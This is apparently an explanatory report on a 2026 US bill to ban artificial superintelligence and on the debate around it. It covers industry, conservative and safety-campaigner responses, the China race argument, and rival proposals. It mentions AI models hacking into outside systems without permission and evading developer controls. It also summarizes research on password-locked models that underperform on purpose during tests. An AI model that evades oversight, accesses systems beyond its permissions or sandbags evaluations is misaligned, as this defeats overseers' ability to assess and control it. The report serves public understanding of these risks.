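Much of the suspicion about the September bill comes from Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which he introduced on 18 June. Its one-time tax would take half the stock of any company with at least $200 million in annual AI revenue, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026).

According to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, a seven-member commission would vote the public's shares to block decisions that hurt Americans and push for policies that help them. The president would nominate the members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Companies with both AI and other businesses would have to separate the two. The fund would start at an estimated $7 trillion and could pay out 5% a year, or $350 billion,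 a little over $1,000 per person in the country.

Conservatives and free-market groups attacked Sanders' idea before he introduced the bill, after he described it in the New York Times. In the R Street Institute's *Sanders’ Soviet approach to AI a failure in-the-making*, Marc Hyden recalled that Sanders had favored public ownership of "utilities, banks and major industries" in 1976. Townhall's *Bernie’s Stupid Scheme to Socialize AI Must Be Stopped* tied the plan to his proposed moratorium on data centers. The Washington Examiner's "power grab" article predicted that companies would try to placate politicians instead of serving customers if the government were their dominant shareholder.

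The argument about concentrated power applies far better to this bill than to the September one. Voting half of a company's shares means helping to run it. Even a news report, the Washington Examiner's *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy*, said the commission would have sweeping influence over the industry and the wider economy. None of the accounts of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act describe its department as having comparable power.

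Gallatin connects the two bills most directly. In June, Gallatin (2026) wrote in *Bernie's Plan to Federalize AI* that Sanders loathed the idea of AI outside the federal government's direct control. Three months later, he attributed the ban to the same motive. Sanders says that AI is escaping the companies' control, and also that the companies' owners have too much control over society. Gallatin asks which of these is the problem, and concludes that Sanders's real objection is to capitalism.

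AI companies can have too much power and also be unable to control their AI, just as the owner of a chemical plant can have too much influence over a town and also be unable to stop the plant from exploding. Gallatin is right that Sanders would want more public control of AI even if it were perfectly safe, and the June bill is good evidence of that, but it doesn't follow that Sanders is using the danger as a pretext.

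The economics also make it less likely that the ban is a pretext for government ownership. The $7 trillion estimate comes from current stock prices, which reflect investors' hopes for much more powerful AI. A permanent ban on superintelligence and an open-ended pause would probably lower those prices and reduce the value of the public's half. If Sanders mainly wanted the government to own a valuable industry, he would have little reason to ban its most valuable product.

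Some people on the right have also considered public ownership of AI companies. Axios called the June plan a "supercharged version" of what members of the Trump administration were already discussing, and *Bernie Sanders wants Americans to own a piece of AI* (Gioino, 2026) also found that the White House appeared to agree with the general idea. The administration had already taken a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. A 50% stake is much larger, and free-market critics can consistently oppose both, but Republicans who accepted the Intel deal have a harder time calling any government stake socialism.

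### Conservatives who share the alarm

Haskins is not the only critic who takes the danger seriously but rejects the bill. *It Wouldn’t Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence* (Townhall, 2026) calls a ban unwise and says the government should focus on regulation and security instead. Unlike Gallatin, it accepts that the government should regulate AI.

Before the bill was introduced, Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, opposed a ban on superintelligence that would last until scientists agreed it was safe. He was speaking in Doom Debates' *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball* (2025), where Tegmark, an MIT professor who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, supported such a ban. They also debated regulation and legal liability, under which developers would pay for the harm their systems cause. Liability does little about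 a catastrophe that would leave nobody to sue, but it may appeal to conservatives because it needs no licensing agency.

Other conservatives are closer to Sanders. In Blaze Media's *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI* (December 2025), an advocate of limited government admitted surprise at sharing the senator's alarm about how fast AI was moving. The writer saw the real divide as between citizens and "the systems built to control them". That view could lead a conservative to oppose a federal department with a veto over AI just as easily as to support a ban on superintelligence.

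The broadcaster Glenn Beck called the June ownership plan Sanders's worst idea ever, according to Blaze Media's *Bernie Sanders drops radical new AI plan*, but in October 2025 he had signed a public statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. That statement was one sentence long and did not call for a department, charters or prison terms.

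## How have AI companies and their allies responded?

The most direct response from the AI industry's side came from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that several AI companies help fund. On 3 September, the day Sanders and Casar announced the bill, ITIF (2026) published a statement in which its president, Daniel Castro, called banning advances in AI "a profound mistake".

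Castro argued that more capable AI could speed up medical and scientific research, raise productivity and lower costs for families, which politicians say they want. He accepted that advanced AI raises real questions, but wrote that its benefits are "already tangible" while many of the worst risks "remain speculative". He wants safety research, testing and security work to continue alongside development, with more support from Congress. He also warned that the bill would give China a strategic advantage.

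The contrast between tangible benefits and speculative risks is a little unfair, because it compares what AI does now with what later AI might do. The sponsors mainly want to stop systems that nobody has built yet, and the benefits of those systems are speculative too. But Castro's objection became stronger twenty days later, when the sponsors released the full text, which bans precursor characteristics. If that ban covers models already in use, as it seems to, the public would lose benefits it already has.

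His point about medicine and research counts more against the pause than against the permanent ban. Much of the progress he hopes for could come from systems that don't outperform people in most domains. But the pause would stop work on better general-purpose models until the new department opened and wrote its rules.

### Who funds ITIF?

ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists the donors that gave it more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year. They include Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. OpenAI is not on the list, though one donor is anonymous. Many of the donors, such as drug companies, railroads and film studios, don't build AI. The list doesn't give the size of each gift.

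The donations are a reason to check Castro's claims, but they don't make him a spokesman for the donors. Anthropic, for one, has described the risks in much starker terms, warning in its leaked stock market prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Companies list almost every conceivable danger in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits, but few list risks of this kind.

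### Silence from the companies

The leading AI companies appear to have said nothing publicly about the bill. Press coverage up to early December includes no statement on it from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or the large technology trade associations. It also includes none from Leading the Future, a political committee that supports candidates who favor light regulation. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others funded the committee in 2025 with more than $100 million. Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill in a personal capacity.

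The companies had little reason to comment. Even before Sanders announced the bill, Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026) judged that AI legislation led by a progressive was unlikely to pass in this Congress, so attacking the bill would mostly have given it publicity. It would also have been awkward, because three of the companies had promised to stop development if they could no longer do it safely. A spokesman who called the bill extreme would have had to explain how it differed from those promises.

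Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Musk all took part in the G20 technology meeting that ended the day before the announcement, Stoll reported. All 20 members endorsed principles there that advise governments against creating new regulators just for AI, according to Forkast. The bill's central proposal is to create such a regulator. Attending the meeting doesn't mean the executives agreed with the principles, and some of them want more regulation than President Trump does. His resistance to government oversight put him at odds with Altman, Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

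Two AI company heads have said they would accept a slowdown if others joined. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies would pause too. Amodei said in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did the same. In practice, both conditions would require China to take part.

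### The China argument

Castro predicted that China would not stop developing advanced AI just because the United States had, and that a pause would therefore give China the lead "while doing nothing to eliminate the underlying risks".

The Trump administration reasons in much the same way. Roll Call reported that Trump, who now calls all AI "superintelligence", told the United Nations in September, "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," and said the United States was ahead of China "by a lot". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has argued that AI will be less safe if another country gets to "set the global standard", according to Responsible Statecraft. Many Democrats also see AI as a race, a view that Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026) described as bipartisan. Sanders rejected it in April, when he brought American and Chinese researchers together to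 discuss the danger.

Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. China will keep developing advanced AI whatever the United States does.
2. The American lead is short enough for China to close it during a pause.
3. The country that gets ahead will gain lasting power over the other.
4. The world will be safer if that country is the United States.

The first claim is probably true, although an American pause would slow China somewhat. Chinese developers have relied heavily on American-designed chips, and they learn from American models, partly by training their own models on the American models' answers. If the United States stopped producing better models, Chinese developers would have no new ones to copy from it. Sanders and Casar also want to use export controls, which could slow China further.

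The second premise seems well supported. The research group Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. Creating a Cabinet department and writing its first rules would almost certainly take longer than that. If Trump is right that the American lead is large, a pause would be less risky, so his claim somewhat weakens his own side's argument.

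The main disagreement is over the fourth premise, which assumes that whoever builds superintelligence will be able to control it, or at least that Americans are much more likely to do so than the Chinese. Sanders doesn't believe anyone could control it, and if he is right, it matters little which country builds it. In the *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, released by his Senate office on 11 May, he described superintelligence as a mind "capable of operating independently beyond our control".

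A simple calculation makes the assumptions on each side clearer. Suppose that without a pause the United States builds superintelligence first, and the chance of disaster is A. With a pause, either the two countries agree to a ban that holds, which happens with probability q, or China builds it first and the chance of disaster is C, including the chance that China uses it to dominate everyone else. The pause is then the safer choice if

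(1 − q) × C < A, which is the same as q > 1 − A/C

If C is 50% and A is 40%, the pause is safer as long as the chance of a lasting agreement is above 20%. If A is only 5%, that chance must be above 90%. These numbers are invented, and the model leaves out a lot, including the benefits Castro cares about. But it shows that the more someone trusts American companies to keep control, the more confident they need to be in a lasting treaty before accepting a pause.

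### Reagan, Gorbachev and who goes first

Sanders answers the China argument by proposing a treaty. His May statement compared AI with nuclear weapons and proposed that top scientists from the United States and China agree on "AI redlines" for dangerous behavior. Common Dreams' *Sanders Urges 'Great Deal Maker' Trump to Forge 'Comprehensive' AI Treaty* (2026) reported a broader appeal on September 14, which Sanders (2026) repeated on Substack on September 20. He wrote that Trump could make "the deal of the century" with Xi Jinping by negotiating both a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, as Reagan and Gorbachev had negotiated an arms agreement "to prevent a nuclear war".

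Their best-known agreement, the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, led the two countries to destroy 2,692 missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. Inspectors can count missiles, and they can find large data centers because these use enormous amounts of power, but it is much harder to tell from outside whether the computers are training a forbidden model or serving customers. An AI treaty would need inspectors inside the data centers, or chips that report how they are being used, and neither government has accepted anything like that.

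Unlike Reagan, Gorbachev paused before he had a deal. In August 1985 he stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to join him. Reagan refused, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

Richard Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons in 1969 is a better precedent for the bill. The United States acted alone, and three years later dozens of countries, including the Soviet Union, signed a treaty banning the weapons. So a country that goes first can get others to follow. But the Soviet Union then secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history. Nixon could accept that risk because the country still had nuclear weapons and his advisers saw little military use for biological ones, whereas few in Washington think advanced AI is of little use.

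Casar prefers the comparison with nuclear nonproliferation. In a television clip (Grabien, *Dem Rep. Casar*), he proposed that countries work together on "nonproliferation of artificial superintelligence" as they did during the Cold War. The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty set up regular inspections of civilian nuclear sites, which may be the most useful model for AI. But the treaty let five countries keep their bombs, while Casar wants no country to have superintelligence. Four other countries have since built nuclear weapons outside the treaty.

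Hassabis and Amodei could accept most of what Sanders wants from a treaty. Many of the more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies who by August had asked the government to support an international effort to pace AI presumably could too. They may still disagree with Sanders about whether an American pause should come before a treaty. The companies' condition that others act too is reasonable for each company alone, but if every company and country waits for the others, none will act. The sponsors would break this deadlock by requiring an American pause at once, accepting the risk that China doesn't follow.

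### What the companies accepted or proposed instead

In the ten weeks after Sanders and Casar released the text of their bill, AI companies signed one agreement and proposed two other plans. All three are much milder than the bill.

| Proposal | Who decides | What triggers a halt | What happens to violators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar bill | Congress sets the ban; a new federal department rules on advanced AI | Superintelligence or any precursor characteristic; for the pause, 10^25 computing operations in training | Up to 20 years in prison; forced dissolution of companies |
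| White House Accord, 29 September | The companies, with outside auditors and committees of their boards | Nothing specific | No legal penalty |
| Anthropic's draft bill, published 16 October | A federal judge, at the request of the Commerce Department | A foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries | The judge can block the model; accounts of the draft mention no prison terms or dissolution |
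| Altman–Brockman proposal, 30 November | AI companies, by agreement | Reaching an agreed limit without proven safeguards | Press accounts mention no penalty |

### The White House Accord

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. Despite its name, the accord has no special rules for superintelligence in the bill's sense. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) points out that the term simply means AI in the accord.

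*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says companies that train and deploy the most advanced models should set up four layers of checks. They should monitor their models' abilities and behavior, have an internal team test whether the monitoring works, hire an independent outside auditor, and have a committee of independent directors oversee the process and make sure problems get fixed. On 3 December the White House said the companies had agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the month.

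The signatories also agreed to ensure that their models don't hack into other systems in unintended ways. By then, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into outside systems without permission. The accord allows a company to build a model that can hack as long as the company prevents unintended hacking, while the bill would make any model with that ability illegal. The accord's approach lets security firms keep useful tools, but it relies on the same companies whose controls had just failed.

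An auditor who found a serious failure would report it to the company's own directors, and the accord gives no one outside the company the power to stop a model. Trump called the commitments "morally binding" and said the firms should police themselves. The signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start". Basu reported that Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, treated it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

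Casar had rejected this kind of voluntary arrangement six days earlier. The outside auditors would address part of his complaint, since the company would no longer be the only judge of its safeguards, but the company would still decide how to respond to a bad report.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has proposed a law that would bind the company itself. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October, after Anthropic showed it to members of Congress. Anthropic confirmed that the draft was genuine and described it as containing "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

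Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine each leading company and its models. The company could pay them, provided the payment didn't depend on the result. If evaluators found an imminent risk above the threshold from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, they would have 72 hours to report it. Commerce could then ask a federal court to block the model.

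The government would have a hard time winning such a case. Hashim (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. The judge would also have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft doesn't also require the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

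Fifty deaths is a low bar for a catastrophe, so imminence would be harder to prove. The OpenAI incident that Sanders and Casar emphasize plainly involved models evading their developer's controls, but Commerce would still have had to show that deaths or a billion dollars in damage were both foreseeable and imminent. Nothing in the sponsors' account of the incident shows that. A model that could speed up AI research but posed no immediate danger would be even further from the threshold, although the Sanders–Casar bill would ban it outright.

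The draft would also override state laws on the most advanced AI, including those of California, New York and Illinois. It would not let the Commerce Department write standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. This seems likely when companies choose and pay their own evaluators and nobody licenses them. Hashim thinks the draft might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today, but credits it with good provisions on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research.

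Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state laws in the company's leaked AI safety bill was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Stanciuc (2026) reported the promise four days after the leak, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

The draft has one advantage over the Sanders–Casar bill. A developer could keep working until the government had proved its case before a judge, which would protect companies from the kind of political pressure that conservatives fear from a licensing department. But the government would have to discover a danger, understand it and win in court before the harm occurred.

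### OpenAI's limits

OpenAI made the proposal closest to the sponsors' concerns. In a 30 November essay, "People must remain in control of the future", Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather go without superintelligence than let it take control of the future away from humanity. They wanted a limit even on safe systems because something vastly beyond human understanding "may also be beyond our control", however well its makers have aligned it with human values (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

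Altman and Brockman want AI companies to agree on how far their systems may exceed human abilities. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would need safeguards before each step up. The limit could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. The Sanders–Casar bill would permanently set the limit at roughly human level across most domains, so it would ban systems that OpenAI's plan assumes companies will build.

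A limit like this needs a measure. A week earlier OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that came next. A model that always gave the right piece a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and a better model would have a lower perplexity. Companies can measure perplexity during training, before they know what the model can do, which is an advantage over the bill's list of traits. They would all have to use the same text and keep it secret so nobody could train on it.

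Perplexity isn't a useful way to compare AI with people. Even small language models from several years ago predicted the next word better than people do, though they were far worse than people at almost everything else. The companies would therefore need another way to decide which score is too far above human ability. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, but he published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI.

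An agreement among competitors to hold back their products could also violate antitrust law, which generally forbids companies to restrict output together, though Congress could grant an exemption. Chinese companies that didn't join would be a harder problem. If only American companies observed the limit, China could catch up and then pass them, which is what Castro fears from a pause. Altman and Brockman would therefore eventually need China's cooperation too.

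## How do AI safety researchers and campaigners judge the bill?

Some employees of Altman and Hassabis want Congress to go much further than their employers have proposed. Cappelletti reported that several current employees of AI companies, along with outside experts, signed a statement supporting the bill when Sanders and Casar released its text. Others who fear the same catastrophe think the bill is the wrong way to prevent it.

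### Endorsements from inside the companies

Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thinks superintelligence could turn out extremely well or extremely badly, and he doesn't want anyone "playing such games". Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who said he spoke only for himself, thinks the current path will most likely lead to "an existential catastrophe for humanity". He called a ban "a positive change for the foreseeable future".

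Scholz's argument depends on a high estimate of the risk, which many of his colleagues would dispute. Cerón Uribe's argument requires only that the risk be too large for a few companies to take on everyone's behalf, so someone who puts the chance of disaster at 5% could accept the argument.

Neither argument clearly supports a permanent ban. If superintelligence could turn out extremely well, people would have a reason to build it once they knew how to do so safely, and "the foreseeable future" is not forever. The 2025 public statement on superintelligence asked for a ban only until there was "broad scientific consensus" on safety and "strong public buy-in", according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. In practice, a permanent ban differs less from a temporary one than it seems to, because Congress can repeal any law, so permanence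 mostly means that the people who want to lift the ban have to win a vote.

The two men work for companies the bill could dissolve, so they had little to gain by supporting it. But their employers have thousands of staff, and a few volunteers can't show what most AI researchers think.

### A call for something more measured

Brendan Steinhauser runs the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. He said the bill's sponsors "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously", but that "a more measured approach is necessary to get this right", Roll Call reported.

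Steinhauser seems to prefer an agreement with China. In an op-ed published on 2 September, he asked Trump and Xi for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal to "end the reckless competition". Sanders also wants a deal with Xi, so the two men may disagree mainly about whether the United States should stop before it has one. They probably also disagree about the size of government. Steinhauser is a longtime Republican strategist who helped organize the Tea Party movement, and the lawmakers he knows best are unlikely to want a new Cabinet department.

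### How the bill compares with campaigners' own plans

The bill's computing threshold isn't extreme compared with the plans that several campaign groups had published before Sanders and Casar announced theirs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose leaders wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, drafted an international agreement that would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the bill's threshold, and restrict research into more efficient training methods. PauseAI, a protest group, wants to halt the training of general systems more powerful than GPT-4 until developers can show that they are safe. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so PauseAI's limit would be close to the bill's.

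MIRI and PauseAI designed their plans for many countries at once, though, while the bill would start with one. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed an alternative in 2025 with Alexandr Wang and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Under their plan, rival states would deter each other from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. This would require no treaty or domestic ban, but each side would need to know what the other was building.

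Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, also favors a treaty. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) argued that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. If every government believed that, a treaty would be fairly easy to keep, since none would want to cheat. But a government may believe its own scientists can keep control of such AI.

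ControlAI also drafted a similar bill for Britain, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in Parliament before Sanders introduced his. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill also covers precursors, includes large fines or prison for violators, and would require the government to seek a global ban. Its definition of superintelligence depends on whether an AI could seriously damage national security by displacing or bypassing human authorities, so it requires no task-by-task comparison with people. ControlAI says more than 100 UK lawmakers support its campaign, but bills from individual members very rarely become law.

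### Can a law define superintelligence?

The American definition does require that comparison, but accounts of the bill don't specify which humans or which tasks should count. In 2023, GPT-4 outscored most human candidates on many school and professional exams, so it might have counted as superintelligent if the tasks were exams and the standard were the average candidate. If the standard is the best expert in each field and the tasks include things like running a company, even today's models may fall short.

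The choice of tasks could decide a close case. Suppose officials draw up a list of 100 tasks and a model beats people at 48 of them. That is less than half, so the model is legal. If officials then add five programming tasks and the model beats people at all five, its total rises to 53 of 105, just over half, and owning the same model becomes a crime.

Resistbot's petition for the bill, *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, admits that people contest the definition of superintelligence. But it cites a point made by Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, that laws routinely cover categories whose boundaries need expert interpretation. The petition also argues that by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent, it may be too late to act.

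Since 1986, American federal law has let prosecutors treat a new drug as illegal if its structure and effects are "substantially similar" to those of a banned one and the seller intends people to consume it. Chemists testify for both sides about what counts as similar, and courts have rejected claims that the law is too vague. But in 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors must prove the defendant knew the drug was controlled or knew the features that made it so. The AI bill requires prosecutors to prove less, because its heavy penalties also apply to recklessness.

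Better drafting could probably fix most of the problem with the definition. Congress could tell the new department to publish its list of tasks and its standard of comparison, and let prosecutors bring cases only under the published version. The clause about systems able to destroy or disempower humanity would be harder to turn into a test, since nobody can safely check whether a system has that ability by trying it out.

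### Can anyone enforce a ban on capabilities?

Enforcement is harder because a developer may break the law before finding out what a new system can do. Tests are also better at finding an ability than at ruling one out. A model that fails a hacking test may lack the skill, or the testers may have prompted it the wrong way.

A model could even perform below its real ability when inspectors test it. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and two colleagues trained language models to do badly at a task unless the prompt contained a password. They could often recover the hidden ability without the password by training the model on a few good examples of the task. That is encouraging for inspectors, but the researchers knew which ability they were looking for and could supply correct answers. Inspectors may have no good examples of an ability that no human has.

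The pause partly gets around this by relying on computing instead of abilities, but a fixed number covers less as methods improve. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. If that continued, the time for it to fall by a factor of ten would be

8 months × log₂(10) ≈ 27 months

A little over two years into the pause, then, a developer could stay just under 10^25 operations and train a model as good as one that needed nearly 10^26 at the start. This is presumably why MIRI also wants to restrict research into efficiency. That would mean policing what scientists study and publish, which the First Amendment makes difficult in the United States.

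A secret training run near the threshold would also be hard to find, because 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips could finish one in under ten months. The chips and their servers would draw about 1.3 megawatts, which is roughly as much as 1,000 American homes use and less than many factories and office buildings use.

The best answer to these objections is that the law wouldn't have to catch everyone. Only a few American companies can build the most capable models, and each needs hundreds of skilled people, any of whom could report a violation. Employees like Cerón Uribe and Scholz might well do so. Investors would also be reluctant to pay for a project that could send them to prison, and someone with 1,000 chips in a warehouse would start far behind the leading companies. This argument seems right for the first few years and for projects inside the United States. It becomes less convincing as the cost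 of a dangerous model falls, and it doesn't cover foreign projects, for which the sponsors rely on treaties and export controls.

### Does a bill that won't pass help the cause?

Supporters of a ban have argued at least as much about politics as about the wording. Discussion began on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, as soon as the sponsors published their one-page summary. In the comments on *Sen. Bernie Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Greg Casar (D-TX) introduce...*, one reader placed the proposal in the top quarter of ban proposals, relative to what they had expected a few months earlier, but in the bottom 35% for how much it politicized the issue. The same reader doubted it would pass but was glad that "at least it's in the Overton window now", the range of ideas treated as politically respectable. Another reader used ControlAI's website to email their representatives.

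A second LessWrong post, *A superintelligence bill was just introduced*, urged people to campaign immediately. It relies on political scientist John Kingdon's theory that policy changes when three things come together: a problem people recognize, a proposal ready to deal with it, and a favorable political mood. The summer's incidents arguably supplied the problem, and Sanders the proposal. The post counts the political mood as favorable too, but that is harder to accept while Republicans control both chambers.

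Another of Kingdon's findings supports the bill better. He found that ideas usually need years of speeches, hearings and failed bills before Congress takes them seriously, a process he called "softening up". On that view, a first bill can be useful even if it fails. The post overstates the bill's novelty by calling it the first major AI legislation proposed in the United States. California already had a law on the most advanced models, and senators had proposed federal laws on them.

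The main worry is that AI safety will become a Democratic cause. *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) reported that progressives in Congress see the ban as a top priority for potential Democratic presidential candidates. "Candidates have got to start talking about it now," Sanders said. If they did, the idea would get far more attention than any LessWrong post could give it. But a LessWrong reader recalled a graph showing that Republican and Democratic senators had spoken out about AGI in roughly similar numbers, and a Democratic primary could end that balance.

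Climate change shows how this can happen. In the late 1990s, about half of Democrats and half of Republicans told Gallup that global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats said so, but only about four in ten Republicans did. Historians disagree about how much of the split came from having Al Gore, a Democratic vice president, as the issue's best-known advocate, and how much came from campaigns the fossil fuel industry paid for.

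The Green New Deal is an even closer comparison. Progressives proposed it in 2019 as a sweeping resolution with no chance of passing, and every Republican senator voted against taking it up. But it changed the Democratic Party. Most of the party's presidential candidates soon had large climate plans, and in 2022 Congress passed the biggest climate law in American history. No Republican voted for that law, and Republicans repealed much of it in 2025. If the Sanders–Casar bill follows the same path, its supporters could get a law the next time Democrats control Congress and the White House, but Republicans might later repeal much of it.

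Sanders has tried to avoid this. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) reported that he had invited senators from both parties to hear from three experts on 16 September: Max Tegmark, Ajeya Cotra and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his work on neural networks. The briefing let Republicans hear the warning from people who weren't asking for their votes, though agreeing to speak doesn't mean the experts endorse the bill.

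Sanders's defenders can also point out that no Republican was offering the same bill. Campaigners could have waited for one who would, but people who expect superintelligence within a few years don't think they have time.

### Which allies to accept

Some safety advocates had doubts about Sanders before September. In March, *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy* warned that his data center bill could set back the political movement best placed to slow AI down. It argued that the public doesn't associate data centers with human extinction, and that stopping construction only in the United States wouldn't slow China. It favored a treaty banning superintelligence, with international monitoring of the computing in data centers.

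The September bill addresses the first complaint, because it bans superintelligence by name. It addresses only part of the second, because the pause would still begin before other countries had agreed to a treaty.

A reader of the magazine Asterisk was more welcoming in a comment on an article about the data center bill. The reader compared AI safety with the movement to build more housing, which brings together free-market economists, property developers and socialists who may detest one another, and hoped that opponents of data centers and people worried about AI risk would end up "in the same room".

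Food & Water Watch, an environmental group that campaigns against data centers, is collecting signatures for the September bill (H.R. 10538 in the House). Its petition, *Congress: Sponsor the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, opens with human extinction rather than water or electricity bills. The group writes that top AI scientists put the chance of AI wiping out humanity above 10%. Some do, including Geoffrey Hinton, but in a 2023 survey of almost 2,800 AI researchers, the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording.

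Allies like these bring members and experience with local campaigns. They also make the cause look more left-wing, which is awkward for someone like Steinhauser, who has to persuade Republicans.

### Does it help or hurt milder bills?

On the day Sanders and Casar announced their plan, the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act in the House. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, publish guidelines for using AI agents safely, Common Dreams reported. The guidelines would be voluntary. They look very moderate next to the 20-year prison terms in Sanders and Casar's plan, and a legislator who wants to do something about AI might welcome the milder option.

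In 2022 Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg published two online experiments on the animal rights and climate movements, with almost 2,800 participants in all. People supported a moderate group more when they had also read about a radical one, because the moderates seemed more reasonable by comparison. But this happened only when the radical group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, and not when it merely had a radical agenda. Sanders and Casar have a radical agenda but use ordinary tactics, so the experiments are weaker evidence that their bill will make moderates look more reasonable.

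California offers better evidence. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophes. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and a year later he signed SB 53, a milder bill by the same state senator, which drew on the experts' report. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. SB 1047 probably made SB 53 possible, but it also alarmed investors. Andreessen Horowitz, one of its main opponents, later helped fund the political committee Leading the Future.

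The same could happen in Congress. Opponents of the Gottheimer–Lawler bill could call it a first step toward Sanders's ban, although that would be an exaggeration, since its guidelines are voluntary and a Republican helped write it. Campaigners who want a ban worry instead that Congress will pass the guidelines and treat the issue as settled.

Casar seems willing to accept less than the full bill. According to Reason, he said his narrower "skinny bill" on recursive self-improvement might attract Republican support.

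## What do Sanders and Steve Bannon share on AI, and do voters agree?

Steve Bannon, who was President Trump's chief strategist in 2017 and now hosts the podcast *War Room*, is the best-known person on the American right who shares Sanders's alarm about AI. He and Sanders spoke one after the other at a conference in Washington on 15 September 2026, eight days before Sanders and Casar released the text of their bill. Both said that AI companies have too much power and that the government should restrain them. But Bannon wanted different restraints, and news reports of the event don't say that he endorsed the bill.

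### The Pro-Human Assembly

The Future of Life Institute, which Max Tegmark co-founded, organized the one-day conference, called the Pro-Human Assembly. The assembly built on the Pro-Human AI Declaration, a set of principles that conservative, progressive and civil society groups had launched in March, according to *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026). The institute says the assembly drew more than 650 leaders and advocates. The New York Times put attendance at several hundred, according to *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026).

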